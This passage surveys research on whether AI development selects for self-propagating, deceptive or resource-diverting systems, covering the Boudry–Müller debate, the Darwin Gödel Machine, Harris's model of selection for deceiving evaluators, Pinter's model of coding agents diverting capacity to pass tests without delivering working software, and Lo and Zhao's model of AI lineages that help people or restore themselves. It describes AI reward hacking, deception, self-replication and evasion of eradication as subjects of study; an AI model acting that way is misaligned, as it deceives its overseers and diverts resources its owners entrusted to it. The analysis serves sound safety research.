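Müller and his co-authors also object that nobody has central control over AI's reproduction. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public. Even if the original company selects for obedience, a social media platform might favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals might favour versions that evade filters. Boudry compares this to medieval farmers, who bred crops without a central plan. If some of the people breeding AI have bad intentions, he argues, the harm still comes from people, as it does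 when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive. He adds that breeders who want different things are less likely to produce one kind of selfish AI.

This kind of diversity would not necessarily protect against self-promotion. A poodle breeder and a sheepdog breeder want different dogs, but both may prefer mothers that have large litters. Buyers of AI may also disagree about what it should do but all overlook the same tendency to make extra copies.

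The exchange continued in the same journal that July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its behaviour, as breeders judge animals, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders did well for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

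Breeders could tolerate missing rare faults because one bad dog does limited damage. Suppose an AI system fails disastrously once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 uses has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, but if people used the system a million times a day, it would fail about once a day. The comparison with dogs is therefore more reassuring for common faults than for rare ones with large consequences.

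The two sides disagree less about what would follow if AI escaped human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which current systems copied themselves, although they do not attribute this to evolution. Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through deliberate release. He also accepts their point that imperfect attempts to eradicate such AI would favour the versions best at evading eradication, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

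They disagree about how cautious to be before then. Müller and his co-authors appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that this principle leaves out what people lose by doing without a technology, and he blames it for harmful opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify an exception.

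Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The HUN-REN Centre reports that Müller and his co-authors want complete, centralised human control over AI's reproduction. Whoever held that control would still need a way to recognise self-promoting machines, as would a single owner of all the machines.

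Whether AI development selects for self-propagation is a separate question from whether AI marks a new stage in the history of life. On the second question, Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that some trends in AI resemble the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single-celled to multicellular life, but that similar changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

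### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of AI coding agents that rewrite their own code. It keeps an archive of agents, uses a language model to create a new version of one of them, and tests that version on coding problems. Because producing a successor is itself a coding task, an agent that becomes better at coding may also become better at producing its successors.

Müller and his co-authors say systems like this one are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry, drawing on the original paper by Zhang and colleagues (2025), sees this system as a case of breeding, even though the agents take part in redesigning themselves. His first reason is that people chose the tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. These are SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. His second is that none of the agents reproduces outside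 the system.

Boudry's reading seems better on the question of self-promotion. An agent in this system has nothing corresponding to h. Its number of successors depends mainly on its test scores, so a tendency to make extra copies would not help it spread. That would change if an agent could decide how many successors to create or how much computing power each received.

The system can still favour traits that nobody wants. Anything that raises an agent's score can spread, including a trick that passes the tests without fixing the software properly. People choose the tests, but the agents that do well on them may have other properties that those people never considered.

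### Harris's theory of self-designing AI

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), by Kenneth Harris of University College London's Institute of Neurology, models the same division of control. In the model, AI programs design their successors without human control, while people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness, f.

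In the standard biological model, fitness is the rate at which an organism reproduces. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness cannot fall. This is Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which in Harris's version takes the form

change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness.

Suppose that half of a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half a fitness of 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average in the next generation is 1.5 + 0.25/1.5, or about 1.67. (The examples with numbers in this discussion of the model are illustrations and do not come from Harris.)

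The theorem fails when offspring differ from their parents. Suppose that half the programs have a fitness of 2 but design only successors with a fitness of 0.5, while the other half have a fitness of 1 and copy themselves exactly. The fitter programs still produce two thirds of the next generation, but average fitness falls from 1.5 to 0.67. This is a limited problem in biology because mutations are usually small, but an AI system could redesign its successor completely.

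Harris therefore replaces the biologist's fixed set of types with a tree of possible designs that branches forever. Each program leads to the successors it might design, with a probability for each, and no line ever returns to an earlier point. He justifies this by the number of possible programs, which exceeds 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion even among those that fit into one terabyte of memory. On such a tree, fitness can rise, fall or approach zero. It falls, for example, if every program in a line designs a single, slightly worse successor.

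In this model, the lineage exponent determines a program's long-run success. It measures how fast the program's whole line of descendants grows. If one unit of a program has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, its lineage exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases, if that limit exists. This is an average growth factor per generation over the whole future of the line.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's line has 3 units and B's has 1.2. A's line then stops growing, and B's catches up after about six generations. After 20 generations, B's line has 38 units and makes up 93 per cent of the total. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 1.2. A company that judged the two programs only by their immediate results would have wrongly chosen A, whose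 line ends up much smaller.

If a program always copies itself exactly and keeps the same fitness, its lineage exponent is its growth factor, so Ely and Szentes can test for invasion by looking at a single generation.

### When fitness rises

Harris then looks for conditions under which average fitness must reach its highest possible value. One plausible candidate, which he calls η-preservation, is insufficient. It requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Suppose a program has a fitness of 1.2 and a 10 per cent chance of designing an equal, and its other successors all fail. If the same is true of each equal, the line shrinks to 12 per cent of its size every generation.

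The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and will only ever copy itself. In the example, the line again shrinks to 12 per cent of its size in the first generation. But the survivors are locked, so the line grows by 20 per cent in each later generation and exceeds its original size after 12 of them. If fitness also has an upper limit, Harris proves that almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that any reachable program has or approaches.

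The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine may serve a similar purpose, because it lets a good agent become a parent again even if its first successors are worse. Harris does not discuss this case. Ely and Szentes' machines, which copy themselves almost perfectly, come close to meeting the locking condition. But in Harris's model each program has its own fitness, which stays the same as other programs spread, whereas their machines make fewer copies when electricity runs short.

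If fitness has no upper limit, the result does not hold. A new program can be so much fitter than everything before it that its descendants far outnumber all the locked copies, even if most of those descendants are useless. This can happen repeatedly, so that a large share of the population is always unfit.

A program can also have high fitness without being useful to people. If a program's average usefulness varies smoothly with its fitness and is bounded, the population's usefulness approaches the average usefulness at maximum fitness. That could be low if, for example, programs get the top scores by exploiting a flaw in a test. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome could be catastrophic even when almost every program is close to maximum fitness.

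### Selection for deception

Harris applies the theory to AI systems that deceive the people who evaluate them. He assumes that fitness is the sum of one part from real ability and another from deception, that an AI could have any combination of the two, and that each evolves independently of the other. Under η-locking and with an upper limit on fitness, both parts then rise to their highest reachable values, because the total can reach its maximum only if both parts do.

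In the following illustration, an AI is either ordinary or able, and either deceptive or not. Each of these four kinds makes up a quarter of the population and copies itself exactly. An ordinary AI has a fitness of 1 and an able one has 1.2, and deception adds 0.1 to either.

| Generation | Ordinary and honest (f = 1) | Ordinary and deceptive (f = 1.1) | Able and honest (f = 1.2) | Able and deceptive (f = 1.3) |
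|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 11.0% | 26.3% | 58.5% |
| 30 | less than 0.1% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 91.1% |

The evaluators do select for ability, since nearly all the AI is able after 30 generations. They could easily conclude from this that their evaluations work. But over the same period, the share of AI that is deceptive has risen from 50 to 92 per cent.

Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. In the example, deception would then neither raise nor lower fitness, so the deceptive share would stay at 50 per cent, though capable AI would still take over. If evaluators could detect deception well enough that it lowered fitness by 0.1, the deceptive share would fall to about 7 per cent after 30 generations. Harris acknowledges that AI could still exploit flaws in an automated test.

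Boudry argues that AI companies already discourage deception by retraining models that appear deceptive. He would accept a Darwinian account only if deception were heritable and advantageous, and deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations. Harris's theorem shows what follows if these conditions hold, but not whether they hold, so the two positions are compatible. Whether deception gains or loses resources on balance remains open. Retraining suggests that deception loses resources when companies detect it, but is little evidence about the deception they miss, which is the kind most likely to increase fitness.

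Harris's model leaves out several things that could change the answer. Its AI systems do not communicate, borrow code from other lines or adapt to what people do, and its people do not become better at spotting deception. Harris also assumes that capability and deceptiveness evolve independently, which would not hold if more capable systems were also better at deceiving people.

### Buyers as breeders

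Most people who influence the spread of AI will do so by buying whatever seems to work best, not by choosing between designs or setting benchmarks. Boudry would still call this human selection, since he counts the often unconscious choices of thousands of farmers as breeding. But we can't predict which traits will spread just by classifying it that way.

The Price equation, which Harris uses to derive Fisher's theorem, gives a more precise answer. For any trait z,

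change in the average of z = covariance of z with relative fitness + average change from parent to offspring.

The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, whether a farmer, a customer or a shortage of memory causes the difference. If copying is exact, a positive covariance makes the trait more common, even if nobody chose the trait or knew about it.

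If buyers in the worked economy judge machines by measured output, an efficient machine and one with h = 1.1 score the same, because they differ only in how they divide their output. If the buyers counted only the goods each machine makes for people, the efficient machine would score higher. People choose the machines in both cases, but they learn about self-promotion only from the second measure.

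Even a good measure works only if buyers act on it strongly enough. A machine that makes h copies stops spreading if buyers turn away at least 1 − 1/h of them, assuming they keep every copy of an efficient machine. This share is about 9 per cent when h = 1.1 and 1 per cent when h = 1.01. Turning away 5 per cent of the copies in both cases would eventually eliminate the smaller error, but the larger one would keep spreading. When records are noisy, the errors that escape detection are usually the smaller ones.

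When people buy AI based on measured performance, they are therefore selecting for the traits that affect the measure. Other traits can spread without anyone selecting them, if they happen to go with a good score or lead to more copies. Dog breeders faced this problem too, but they lived with their dogs and could notice faults they had not been looking for. A company that buys AI based on a test score may have much less chance to notice such faults.

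AI development could select for self-propagation if models help choose their successors. A company might use its current model to grade candidates to replace it. People would still own the computers and could overrule the grades. But if the model gave higher grades to candidates that resembled it, and the company usually followed its advice, that preference could pass from one generation to the next even if no customer had paid for it.

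## Whether market prices restrain AI that diverts resources

Ely and Szentes' machines do not respond to prices, so the market can stop them only by changing what their owners do. An AI agent that cares partly about its owner's profit would respond to prices itself. Pinter studies how far prices can restrain such an agent when it also values something its owner does not.

He calls it diversion when an agent uses some of its owner's computing capacity for an unauthorised task. In his running example, a software firm's coding agent uses part of its capacity to pass performance tests without delivering the software the firm needs. A sincere attempt to fix a bug does not count as diversion, even if it fails.

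### The agent's choice

Each firm has A units of AI capacity. Its agent diverts b units and leaves a = A − b units for useful work. The owner then hires workers, and the firm produces its output. The agent chooses b to maximise

J = m(X) × Π(A − b; p, w) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

The firm's profit Π depends on the useful capacity A − b, the output price p and the wage w. After production, a common loss may destroy part of every firm's output. Given that risk, a firm can expect to keep a share m(X) of its profit, where X is the total capacity that all agents divert.

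The second term is the proxy score, an apparent achievement such as a passed test. The weight ψ (psi) measures how much the agent values this score. The scale b₀ determines how quickly the gains from further diversion shrink. Once the agent has diverted b₀ units, diverting a little more adds half as much to the score as it did at the start.

If the agent diverts anything, its best choice satisfies the first-order condition

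m(X) × Πₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b),

where Πₐ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity. The left side is the expected profit that the agent gives up by diverting another unit, and the right side is what that unit adds to its score.

In the paper's main example, A = 1, b₀ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.023. If no agent diverted anything, another unit of useful capacity would add 0.20 to profit and another unit of diversion would add 0.23 to the score, so every agent diverts some capacity. If ψ were 0.020 or less, an economy with no diversion would be an equilibrium, so agents could have the wrong aims without acting on them.

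Owners in this model know exactly what their agents value, but they cannot prevent diversion because they cannot change the agents' reward rules or control how the agents use the capacity.

### How falling wages restrain diversion

When agents divert capacity, employees have a smaller amount of useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer employees at the current wage. The number of workers in the economy is fixed, so the wage falls until firms employ all of them. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline.

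In the main example, a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by 0.4 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in useful AI raises it by 0.2 per cent. Suppose every agent diverted half its capacity. At the old wage, the marginal return to useful AI would rise by 59 per cent because useful AI had become scarcer. The wage would also fall by 13 per cent, bringing the total increase to 74 per cent. Most of the restraint in this example therefore comes from diminishing returns inside the firm, and the rest comes from the labour market.

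The labour market matters more if production has constant returns to labour and useful AI together. An agent's diversion then raises the marginal return to the remaining useful capacity only by lowering wages.

This restraint leaves people worse off. In the illustration, output falls by 13 per cent and the wage falls too. The restraint works only if the agent gives some weight to profit, since an agent that pursued only higher test scores would not respond to wages.

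### How a common risk weakens the restraint

The probability of the common loss is q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ (xi) measures how strongly diversion raises the risk. This formula is reasonable if, for example, diversion causes incidents at random and each has some chance of spreading to every firm. Incidents could spread through shared software, or because agents interfere with systems outside their own firm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

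If the loss occurs, people keep only a fraction ρ (rho) of output. The expected share of profit kept is therefore

m(X) = 1 − q(X) + ρq(X).

More diversion makes the loss more likely and lowers m, so the agent expects less profit from useful work. Its proxy score stays the same, because the loss does not affect a test the agent has already passed. Useful work becomes less attractive relative to diversion, so the agent diverts more.

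The agents' choices together create the total risk, but each agent is too small to affect it and so takes it as given. In equilibrium, the amount of diversion that agents expect must equal the amount their choices produce.

### Three equilibria

In his main example, Pinter sets ξ = 5 and ρ = 0.01 and finds three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3, 35 and 87 per cent of capacity. The table's other columns are illustrations calculated from his parameters.

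| Capacity diverted | Probability of common loss | Expected share of profit kept (m) | Marginal return to useful AI before the loss | Expected marginal return | Expected consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The marginal return to useful AI rises fivefold between the first and last rows, which by itself would discourage diversion. But the share of profit that firms expect to keep falls by a factor of nearly forty. Agents therefore have good reason to do useful work when they expect little diversion and to divert resources themselves when they expect a lot.

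The middle equilibrium is unstable. Suppose agents keep revising their expectations to match the diversion those expectations produced. Diversion falls towards 3 per cent if they first expect 30 per cent, but rises towards 87 per cent if they first expect 40 per cent. Pinter uses this rule to test stability, but the model does not describe how a real economy would move between equilibria.

Small changes in the agents' aims can also have large effects. The only equilibrium has no diversion when ψ is below about 0.0167 and high diversion when ψ is above about 0.0272. In the example, the low-diversion equilibrium disappears when diversion reaches about 15 per cent, leaving only an equilibrium with about 90 per cent diversion.

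The high-diversion equilibrium depends on strong assumptions, including a common loss that destroys 99 per cent of output (ρ = 0.01). If the loss destroyed half of output and the other parameters stayed the same, the only equilibrium would have diversion of about 1.9 per cent. If the loss reduced the proxy score in the same proportion as profit, the risk would no longer favour diversion, and agents would divert about 1.4 per cent. Both diversion figures are illustrations, not results from the paper.

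Pinter gives a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium:

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1,

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI increases by 1 per cent. The left side is about 1.7 in the main example. A value above 1 does not prove that there are several equilibria, but a value below 1 rules them out.

### Automation and shared control

In a version of the model with constant returns, automation reduces diversion. A smaller role for labour weakens the restraining effect of wages, but it also makes useful AI more valuable, which outweighs the first effect. As labour's share of income falls from 65 to 55 per cent, diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of AI capacity, output rises by about 5 per cent and wages fall by about 11 per cent. These figures assume that AI capacity is fixed, and diversion could rise again if automation led firms to install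 more.

A single AI controller that serves many firms can also change the result, because its choices are large enough to affect wages and the common risk. When the controller diverts resources, its client firms pay lower wages, which partly offsets their lost production and encourages the controller to divert more. But diversion also puts all its clients' profits at risk, which encourages it to divert less. The net effect depends on how strongly diversion raises the risk.

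### Why firms install too much AI capacity

Pinter next lets owners choose how much capacity to install before the agents act. Each owner correctly predicts how much its own agent will divert, but treats wages and the common risk as fixed. That assumption is reasonable for one small firm, but it fails when all firms expand, because they raise wages, which weakens price discipline, and increase total diversion, which raises the risk.

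In Pinter's example of this problem, the loss destroys half of output and the agents divert 34 per cent of capacity. Firms install 1 unit of capacity, but people would be best off with about 0.86 units. At 1 unit, the marginal benefit to owners and the marginal cost are both 0.200, while the marginal benefit to society is only 0.141. Pinter divides the gap of 0.059 into three effects. The amounts in the table are illustrative and calculated from his formulas and parameters.

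| What owners leave out | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Expansion raises wages, so agents divert more of the new capacity | 0.012 |
| More diversion raises the common risk, so agents expect less profit and divert still more | 0.003 |
| The higher risk makes people more likely to lose output | 0.044 |

The higher wages only move income from owners to workers, so they are not a loss in themselves. They cause harm through the way agents respond to them, but in this example three quarters of the gap comes from the direct risk to people's output, which would exist even if agents ignored wages.

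All three effects reduce welfare in any one-sector equilibrium where agents divert some capacity and the risk feedback is less than one for one. Feedback is less than one for one when a small increase in expected diversion raises actual diversion by less than that increase. In such an equilibrium, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off. At a fragile equilibrium, like the middle one in the main example, the feedback is stronger and the conclusion reverses.

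The wage effect also depends on timing. If owners hire workers before the agents allocate capacity, each owner accounts for how hiring affects its agent, and the private return no longer leaves out the wage effect. The risk effects remain, so firms still install too much capacity.

### When one sector has too little capacity

The conclusion can change when the economy has two sectors. Suppose a final product combines software with consumer devices, and AI agents work in both industries. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The higher price of software then gives its agents a reason to do more useful work. Device makers do not benefit from that extra work, so they may install too little capacity.

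In Pinter's numerical example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents divert 0.25 per cent. Each extra unit of software capacity raises total diversion by 0.634 units, while each extra unit of device capacity lowers it by 0.021. Slightly expanding software capacity would reduce welfare, and slightly expanding device capacity would increase it.

About 94 per cent of the gain comes from the price effect rather than the reduction in diversion. The price effect would remain even if the common risk stayed the same. When Pinter tries 27 combinations of ψ for the two sectors, a small expansion of device capacity increases welfare in 25 of them, even though total diversion rises in 11 of those 25.

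The result does not always hold. If device agents take much longer to run out of rewarding ways to divert capacity, an expansion in devices makes people worse off. It also fails if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other, because a shortage of software then raises its price less.

These differences matter for a charge on AI capacity. Pinter considers one that firms pay when they install capacity and that the government returns to households. With a charge equal to 10 per cent of the average marginal cost of installing capacity, the welfare effects in the example are equivalent to these changes in consumption:

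| Sector that pays the charge | Equivalent change in consumption |
|---|---|
| Software | +0.078% |
| Devices | −0.032% |
| Both | +0.047% |

A charge on both sectors helps because the benefit of reducing software capacity outweighs the harm of reducing device capacity. But a government that wanted to charge only software would need to know which sector's diversion was more harmful. The gains are also small enough that the cost of running the scheme, which the model does not include, could cancel them.

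### Spending on verification

Owners could also make diversion less rewarding by paying for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that does not work. In Pinter's model, s units of verification multiply the starting weight on the proxy score by e^(−s).

More verification reduces diversion in a stable equilibrium, but owners may buy too much or too little of it. Each owner judges the benefit at the current wage. When all firms verify more, they do more useful work and compete for the same workers, which raises the wage. The higher wage makes useful AI less profitable, and agents undo part of the improvement. If there were no common risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification. When there is one, extra verification also protects other firms, so its overall effect on welfare can be positive or negative.

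Moving money from capacity to verification avoids the problem with wages. In one example, firms choose 1.196 units of capacity and 0.812 units of verification, and agents divert 0.443 units of the capacity. Suppose firms install 0.0054 fewer units of capacity and buy 0.01 more units of verification, which leaves total spending almost unchanged. If the common risk stayed the same, agents would divert 0.0054 fewer units and do the same useful work, so wages would not rise. The lower diversion then reduces the common risk, which encourages more useful work and makes people less likely to suffer a loss.

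Pinter reports that this shift raises welfare by about 0.037 per unit of verification. His formulas imply that more verification without a cut in capacity would also raise welfare in this example, but by only about 0.018 per unit. The wage effect subtracts 0.006 and the effects of lower risk add 0.024. More verification alone would reduce welfare only if the common risk were roughly a quarter of its value in the example or less.

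Whatever the result of that comparison, shifting money from capacity to verification raises welfare whenever agents divert some capacity, diversion raises the common risk, the risk feedback is less than one for one, and owners have already chosen the combination of capacity and verification that is best for them. The same holds in the two-sector model, even in a sector that would benefit from more capacity. However, the model assumes that verification reduces the reward for diversion. If agents learned to pass the hidden tests too, firms would have spent money on verification and given up capacity for little benefit.

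### Parameter values from AI models

To estimate realistic values, Pinter asked four language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) for three assessments each. He described a hypothetical British economy of 10,000 identical software firms, each using an AI coding agent for 1,000 hours over a year. A common loss had to destroy at least 5 per cent of annual output to count.

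| Quantity | Range of the twelve central assessments |
|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted if there were no common risk | 1–6.5% |
| Probability of a common loss if agents diverted 10% of capacity | 0.5–2.5% |
| Share of income left after a common loss | 80–90% |

With these values, the model has one equilibrium in every case. Agents divert between 1.01 and 6.63 per cent of capacity, and the probability of a common loss is between 0.10 and 1.33 per cent. The common risk adds at most 0.126 percentage points to diversion.

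These numbers are language models' estimates for an imaginary economy, not observations of firms or agents. The low level of diversion is largely an input, because the models supplied it and the calculation barely changed it. The new result is that the common risk has little effect if the models' answers are right.

The respondents also interpreted diversion differently. Some took it to mean cheating on tests inside a firm, while others included interference with shared systems, which would be much more likely to cause a common loss. Pinter could not verify the exact model versions or settings. Three answers from one model are unlikely to be independent, and different models may share mistakes because they learned from similar text. Agreement among the twelve answers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among twelve separate studies.

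Two of the models' 36 scenarios, both among the less likely ones, were far worse, implying common-loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter also found a combination of values, all within the ranges in one response, that produces three equilibria. No model proposed that combination, and the survey gives no probability for it. He suggests estimating the economic model from data on how much capacity agents divert and how they respond to prices and reward rules.

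### Comparison with self-copying machines

Price discipline changes an agent's behaviour but not its aims, so an agent that had stopped diverting resources could start again if the wage rose or the common risk increased. In Ely and Szentes' transparent economy, by contrast, the right prices eliminate the faulty software.

Transparency can be enough in Ely and Szentes' economy, but the owners in Pinter's model already know their agents' aims and still cannot prevent diversion. They need some control over how the agents use their capacity, which verification provides. They cannot switch to a better agent because every agent within a sector has the same aims. Pinter suggests studying competition among AI providers in later work.

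Nothing reproduces in Pinter's model, so an agent that diverts a lot does not become more common. Prices can therefore hold diversion at a low level indefinitely, even if they never eliminate it. In Ely and Szentes' economy, however, their theorem on imperfect monitoring rules out a similarly small, stable loss.

The restraint might not last if agents' aims could change from one generation to the next. Suppose diverted capacity helped agents make copies of themselves, and selection therefore raised the average ψ by 1 per cent per generation. Starting from 0.023 in the main example, ψ would pass 0.0272 after 17 generations. Diversion would rise gradually from 3 to about 15 per cent, and then the low-diversion equilibrium would disappear. Neither paper analyses this scenario, which combines assumptions from both. It also assumes that selection favours diversion, whereas owners who copied their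 most profitable agents would select for less diversion.

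## Whether selection can favour AI that serves people

In the self-copying economy of Ely and Szentes, making more goods for people never helps a machine leave more copies. Two models from 2026 give helpful AI an advantage. In one, when something goes wrong, people rescue the AI systems that helped them. In the other, AI agents need partners to produce anything and can turn away partners that give people too little. Helping still uses resources that an AI system could have used to grow, so it survives only if the advantage outweighs the lost growth.

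### Helping people as insurance

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT set out the first model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated November 2026. Copies of one AI system can all fail together because they share weights, data centres or a power supply. Today, it is mostly people who get them running again. If people give priority to restarting systems that have helped them, helping people insures a lineage against failures that could wipe it out.

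The individual in the model is an instance, a fixed amount of computing capacity that runs AI. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance spends everything it earns on growth and finances m new instances. A helpful instance gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people, so it finances only m(1 − c). Lineages differ in f, the share of their instances that help, and each generation inherits f from the last.

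With probability p, a generation brings a shock that stops every instance. People restore a helpful instance with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. An instance that people restore leaves R_H new instances. The lineage's own repairs add R_A for every instance, helpful or not. The lineage's growth rate is the average logarithm of its growth factor:

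p × log(R_A + R_H × [fs + (1 − f)(1 − s)]) + (1 − p) × log(m[1 − cf]).

The logarithm matters because growth factors multiply from one generation to the next. A lineage that doubles nineteen times and then falls to zero has no descendants, even though its average growth factor is 1.9.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, p = 0.05, c = 0.10 and m = 2. People target perfectly (s = 1), each instance they restore leaves one new instance (R_H = 1), and AI cannot restore itself (R_A = 0). The growth factors in the table are illustrative and follow from these values.

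| Share that helps (f) | Normal generation | Shock | Simple average | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.87 | 1.760 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 1.777 |
| 0.75 | 1.85 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 1.768 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.748 |

The lineage that never helps has the highest simple average growth, but it dies out at the first shock. The one that always helps loses nothing in a shock but grows more slowly in every normal generation. The lineage in which half the instances help does best. If it started at the same size as the lineage that always helps, it would be about 28 times as large after 200 generations that included ten shocks.

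The best share here is p/c, or 0.05/0.10. If shocks came half as often, only a quarter of the instances would help.

AI that is useful to people in general gets no such protection. If AI services made people richer and they then bought more AI of every kind, self-directed lineages would gain as much as helpful ones without giving anything up to help. When people cannot direct their support at all (s = 0.5), selection favours giving no help, however much good the help would do.

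People can also reward AI in normal times. Let B be the reward as a fraction of what an instance normally earns. Selection favours full help whenever (2s − 1) × B is at least c. With a targeting accuracy (s) of 90 per cent and c = 0.10, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. This may be the most practical remedy in the model, because it does not depend on disasters and buyers already pay for work they find useful. But buyers still have to recognise useful work.

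### Two thresholds

Without rewards in normal times, the share of help that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + R_A/R_H) / (2s − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The amount subtracted reflects two ways to get insurance without helping. People may restore self-directed instances by mistake, and the lineage may restore itself.

For selection to favour any help, targeting accuracy must therefore be above

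[(1 − p)c(1 + R_A/R_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p],

and the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it, must satisfy

R_A/R_H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

These are two ways of writing the same condition, so better targeting can make up for some autonomy. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.10, accuracy must exceed 74 per cent even if AI cannot restore itself at all, and even perfect targeting fails once R_A reaches 53 per cent of R_H. If shocks come in only 2 per cent of generations, the required accuracy rises to about 86 per cent, and perfect targeting fails once R_A reaches about 20 per cent of R_H.

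The following illustration uses p = 0.05 and c = 0.10 to show how much help selection favours.

| Targeting accuracy | R_A/R_H = 0 | R_A/R_H = 0.2 | R_A/R_H = 0.4 | R_A/R_H = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 12% | 0 |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 18% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The insurance also works best when a lineage can mix the two behaviours. Lo and Zhao assume that each instance acts independently, but copies of one model share weights and may behave alike. If every instance in a lineage does the same thing in a given generation, mixing no longer spreads the risk, and selection favours either full help or none. In the example, this raises the accuracy threshold from 74 to 88 per cent and lowers the limit on R_A/R_H from 0.53 to 0.16, though every instance helps when these stricter limits are met.

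### How the conditions erode

Selection can weaken both conditions. A lineage can become less dependent on people by investing in its own repairs. In the first example, each unit of resources spent on helping people brings a lineage 10 units of restoration. If a unit spent on backup systems provides more than 10, selection favours lineages that build backups and stop helping. The change is abrupt because the option that provides more restoration per unit replaces the other entirely. Such a lineage still spends about 5 per cent of its resources on protection, but none of that goes to people.

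AI's dependence on people can also fall without new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount of AI after each shock, a larger AI population means less restoration for each instance. Suppose people target restoration perfectly and R_A/R_H is 0.2, so selection favours 31 per cent help. If the AI population triples, the ratio rises to 0.6 and selection favours no help. This loss becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without human support, but otherwise shocks may shrink the population enough for AI's help to return.

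The third problem arises among people, because finding out which AI deserves support takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the help that targeted support encourages. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target their support and those who give it indiscriminately, and assume that children inherit their parents' type. If both types benefit equally, those who avoid the effort have more descendants and targeting disappears.

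Targeting can survive if people who target keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once enough people do it. In the example with p = 0.05 and c = 0.10, if some people target perfectly and the rest choose at random, the perfect targeters must make up more than 49 per cent of the population before selection favours any help. An even larger share may have to target before they gain more than they lose by doing so.

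Biological inheritance poorly describes how companies and governments decide which AI to support, and those decisions can change in much less than a human generation. But free-riding does not depend on inheritance. When one company pays to evaluate AI, its competitors benefit from better-behaved AI without paying. A rule that makes everyone contribute could solve this, as it could for firms that check copies against a master.

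### Why some help may not be enough

The share of help that is best for a lineage's growth need not be enough for people. In Lo and Zhao's equation for human population growth, helpful instances raise the growth rate by an amount proportional to β₊ and self-directed ones lower it in proportion to β₋. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they become, people need a helpful share of at least

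β₋ / (β₊ + β₋).

If a self-directed instance does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, at least a third of instances must help for the benefits to offset the harm. In the earlier example, with perfect targeting and R_A/R_H = 0.2, selection favours 31 per cent helping, which is too few. AI would still do useful work for people, but as it became more abundant, its net effect would be harmful and the human population would eventually die out. This assumes that AI can outgrow people without their help.

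If people's ability to restore AI depends on how many people there are, the outcome can depend on luck. A larger human population can offer more protection, which encourages AI to help and lets the population grow further, while a smaller one offers less and may keep shrinking. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing and number of shocks, people came out ahead within ten human generations 52 per cent of the time. Early shocks helped people by slowing the growth of AI while human capacity was still building up.

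In this model, AI that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive people to extinction. As the number of people falls, they can restore less AI, so each shock does more damage to the AI population and AI does less harm to people. Dependence on people limits the harm AI can do even when it does not make AI helpful enough.

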